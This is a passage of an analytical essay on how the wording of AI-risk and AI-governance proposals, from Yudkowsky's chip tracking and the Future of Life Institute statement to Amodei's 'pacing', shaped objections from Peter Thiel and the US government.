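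Thiel began again in Nashville on 28 September 2026. In *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*, Motycka describes about six hours of history and religion over four consecutive Monday evenings. By then, fear of AI had become central to Thiel's argument. According to Causeur's *L'Antéchrist, c'est les autres*, he sees the Antichrist as a system, a single world government that exploits people's fear of AI to establish itself in the name of peace and safety.

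Politico obtained recordings of the first two Nashville evenings. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that in them Thiel accused Obama and the pope of using an unpopular technology to make themselves popular. He also said that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". In San Francisco he had singled out Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but this accusation covers the whole movement, including people who work on malaria or the treatment of farm animals and have no opinion about world government.

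Thiel has money at stake. Causeur notes that he remains an investor in OpenAI and that Palantir sells surveillance tools to the Pentagon and the American immigration police. Tuddenham adds that, according to critics, Thiel's Antichrist looks a lot like the people who want to regulate his businesses. This conflict of interest is serious, but it does not refute his warning, and Caplan gave much the same one years earlier without any theology.

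It is much harder to say how many people the lectures persuaded. Thiel has close ties to President Trump and Vice President Vance, so a few listeners may matter more than a large audience would. But much of the press coverage is mocking, and some of it may have won sympathy for the people he named.

### Washington and global AI governance

The American government has rejected global control more plainly. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. Kratsios was once Thiel's chief of staff, but an administration so protective of American sovereignty had little need of Thiel's influence to take this position.

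The General Assembly had created two new bodies the month before, a scientific panel on AI and a regular international dialogue about governing it. Neither can give orders to any country, but the phrase "global governance" still provoked a flat refusal. A change of vocabulary is unlikely to win over officials who reject such a mild name for two weak bodies.

Changing the subject can do more. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. Checking whether countries are secretly making such weapons would intrude on them far more than a scientific panel does. But Trump was talking about a specific type of weapon and an American initiative, and he did not call it governance. Announcing an effort is much easier than opening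 American laboratories to foreign inspectors, so his speech shows only that the government was willing to be associated with the idea.

### Bans and pacing

Campaigners have also tried narrower wording. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to the largest AI training runs. To enforce it, he wrote, governments should track the chips and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. He was proposing that states act under an international agreement, which is much more legitimate than a pivotal act by a private group. But many readers remembered only the air strike, which made him easy to portray as a fanatic.

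In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on large-scale risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The one-sentence statement does not mention inspectors, bombs or a world authority. Prominent AI researchers signed it, as did Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, American conservatives who have spent years denouncing global institutions.

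Their signatures are the best evidence that people hostile to world government can still accept some worldwide limits on AI, but signing committed them to little. A prohibition works only if it binds China, the United States and every AI company, so it would need rules on inspections and penalties, which the statement leaves out and Bannon may oppose. The statement was not deceptive, because it was presented as a demand and not a plan, but some of its broad support may depend on the missing details.

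The mildest of these phrases comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published in September 2026. He asked the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Tuddenham reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly backed the call. "Pacing" sounds sensible, and because it specifies no speed, people who would disagree about every actual limit can all support it.

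Altman and Musk gave up little by speaking favourably at that stage, and a slower race may suit companies that are already ahead. If one company or country refuses to keep to the agreed pace, the others will have to argue about enforcement, as the parties to any arms-control treaty do. Amodei's wording postpones that argument, which may be useful if companies learn to cooperate in the meantime, but may be harmful if they discover only in an emergency that they had agreed to different things.

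### How much the words explain

One can separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the policy by asking whether an objection would remain if the speaker kept the policy but changed the wording, and then whether it would remain if the policy were narrower. The answers in the table are judgments, because nobody has run an experiment on these cases.

| Objection | Same policy, better wording | Narrower policy |
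|---|---|---|
| Longtermists mean only themselves when they say "we" | Somewhat weaker | Much weaker if outsiders gain a real veto |
| A pivotal act would overrule everyone else | Almost unchanged | Much weaker if governments act openly under a treaty |
| Bostrom's paper invites total surveillance | Weaker, but at some cost in candour | Much weaker if only certain laboratories are under watch |
| Regulating AI leads to the Antichrist | Unchanged | Almost unchanged |
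| International bodies must not govern AI | Slightly weaker | Weaker if the rules cover one weapon |

Thiel is the clearest case of an opponent who would have objected even if existential-risk organisations had never talked of world control. In San Francisco he counted tax treaties, financial surveillance and the machinery of sanctions as parts of an "Antichrist-like system", though no existential-risk organisation designed any of them. According to Talking Points Memo's *A Spooky Halloween With Peter Thiel and the Antichrist* (2026), he uses "peace and safety" to stand for a regulatory state that includes the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines in only one country. In Nashville he attacked Barack Obama, who has written no papers about singletons and had only urged the Democrats to prepare a clear plan for AI policy.

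The published discussions of singletons and pivotal acts made it easier for Thiel to accuse particular people of wanting world government, and made the accusation more plausible. He could name the philosopher who had defined the singleton and thought one would probably form, rather than having to infer the wish from support for safety rules. A listener who checked would find the definition within minutes, but might not read as far as the passage on bad singletons.

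Wording matters more to people who have not yet taken a side, such as an official deciding whether to read a report or a student deciding whether to apply for a job. An organisation that wants inspections of one technology can say so to them, and explain who would appoint the inspectors and who could dismiss them. If the organisation privately hoped that the inspectorate would grow into a singleton, outsiders would soon find out, because its staff write on public forums.
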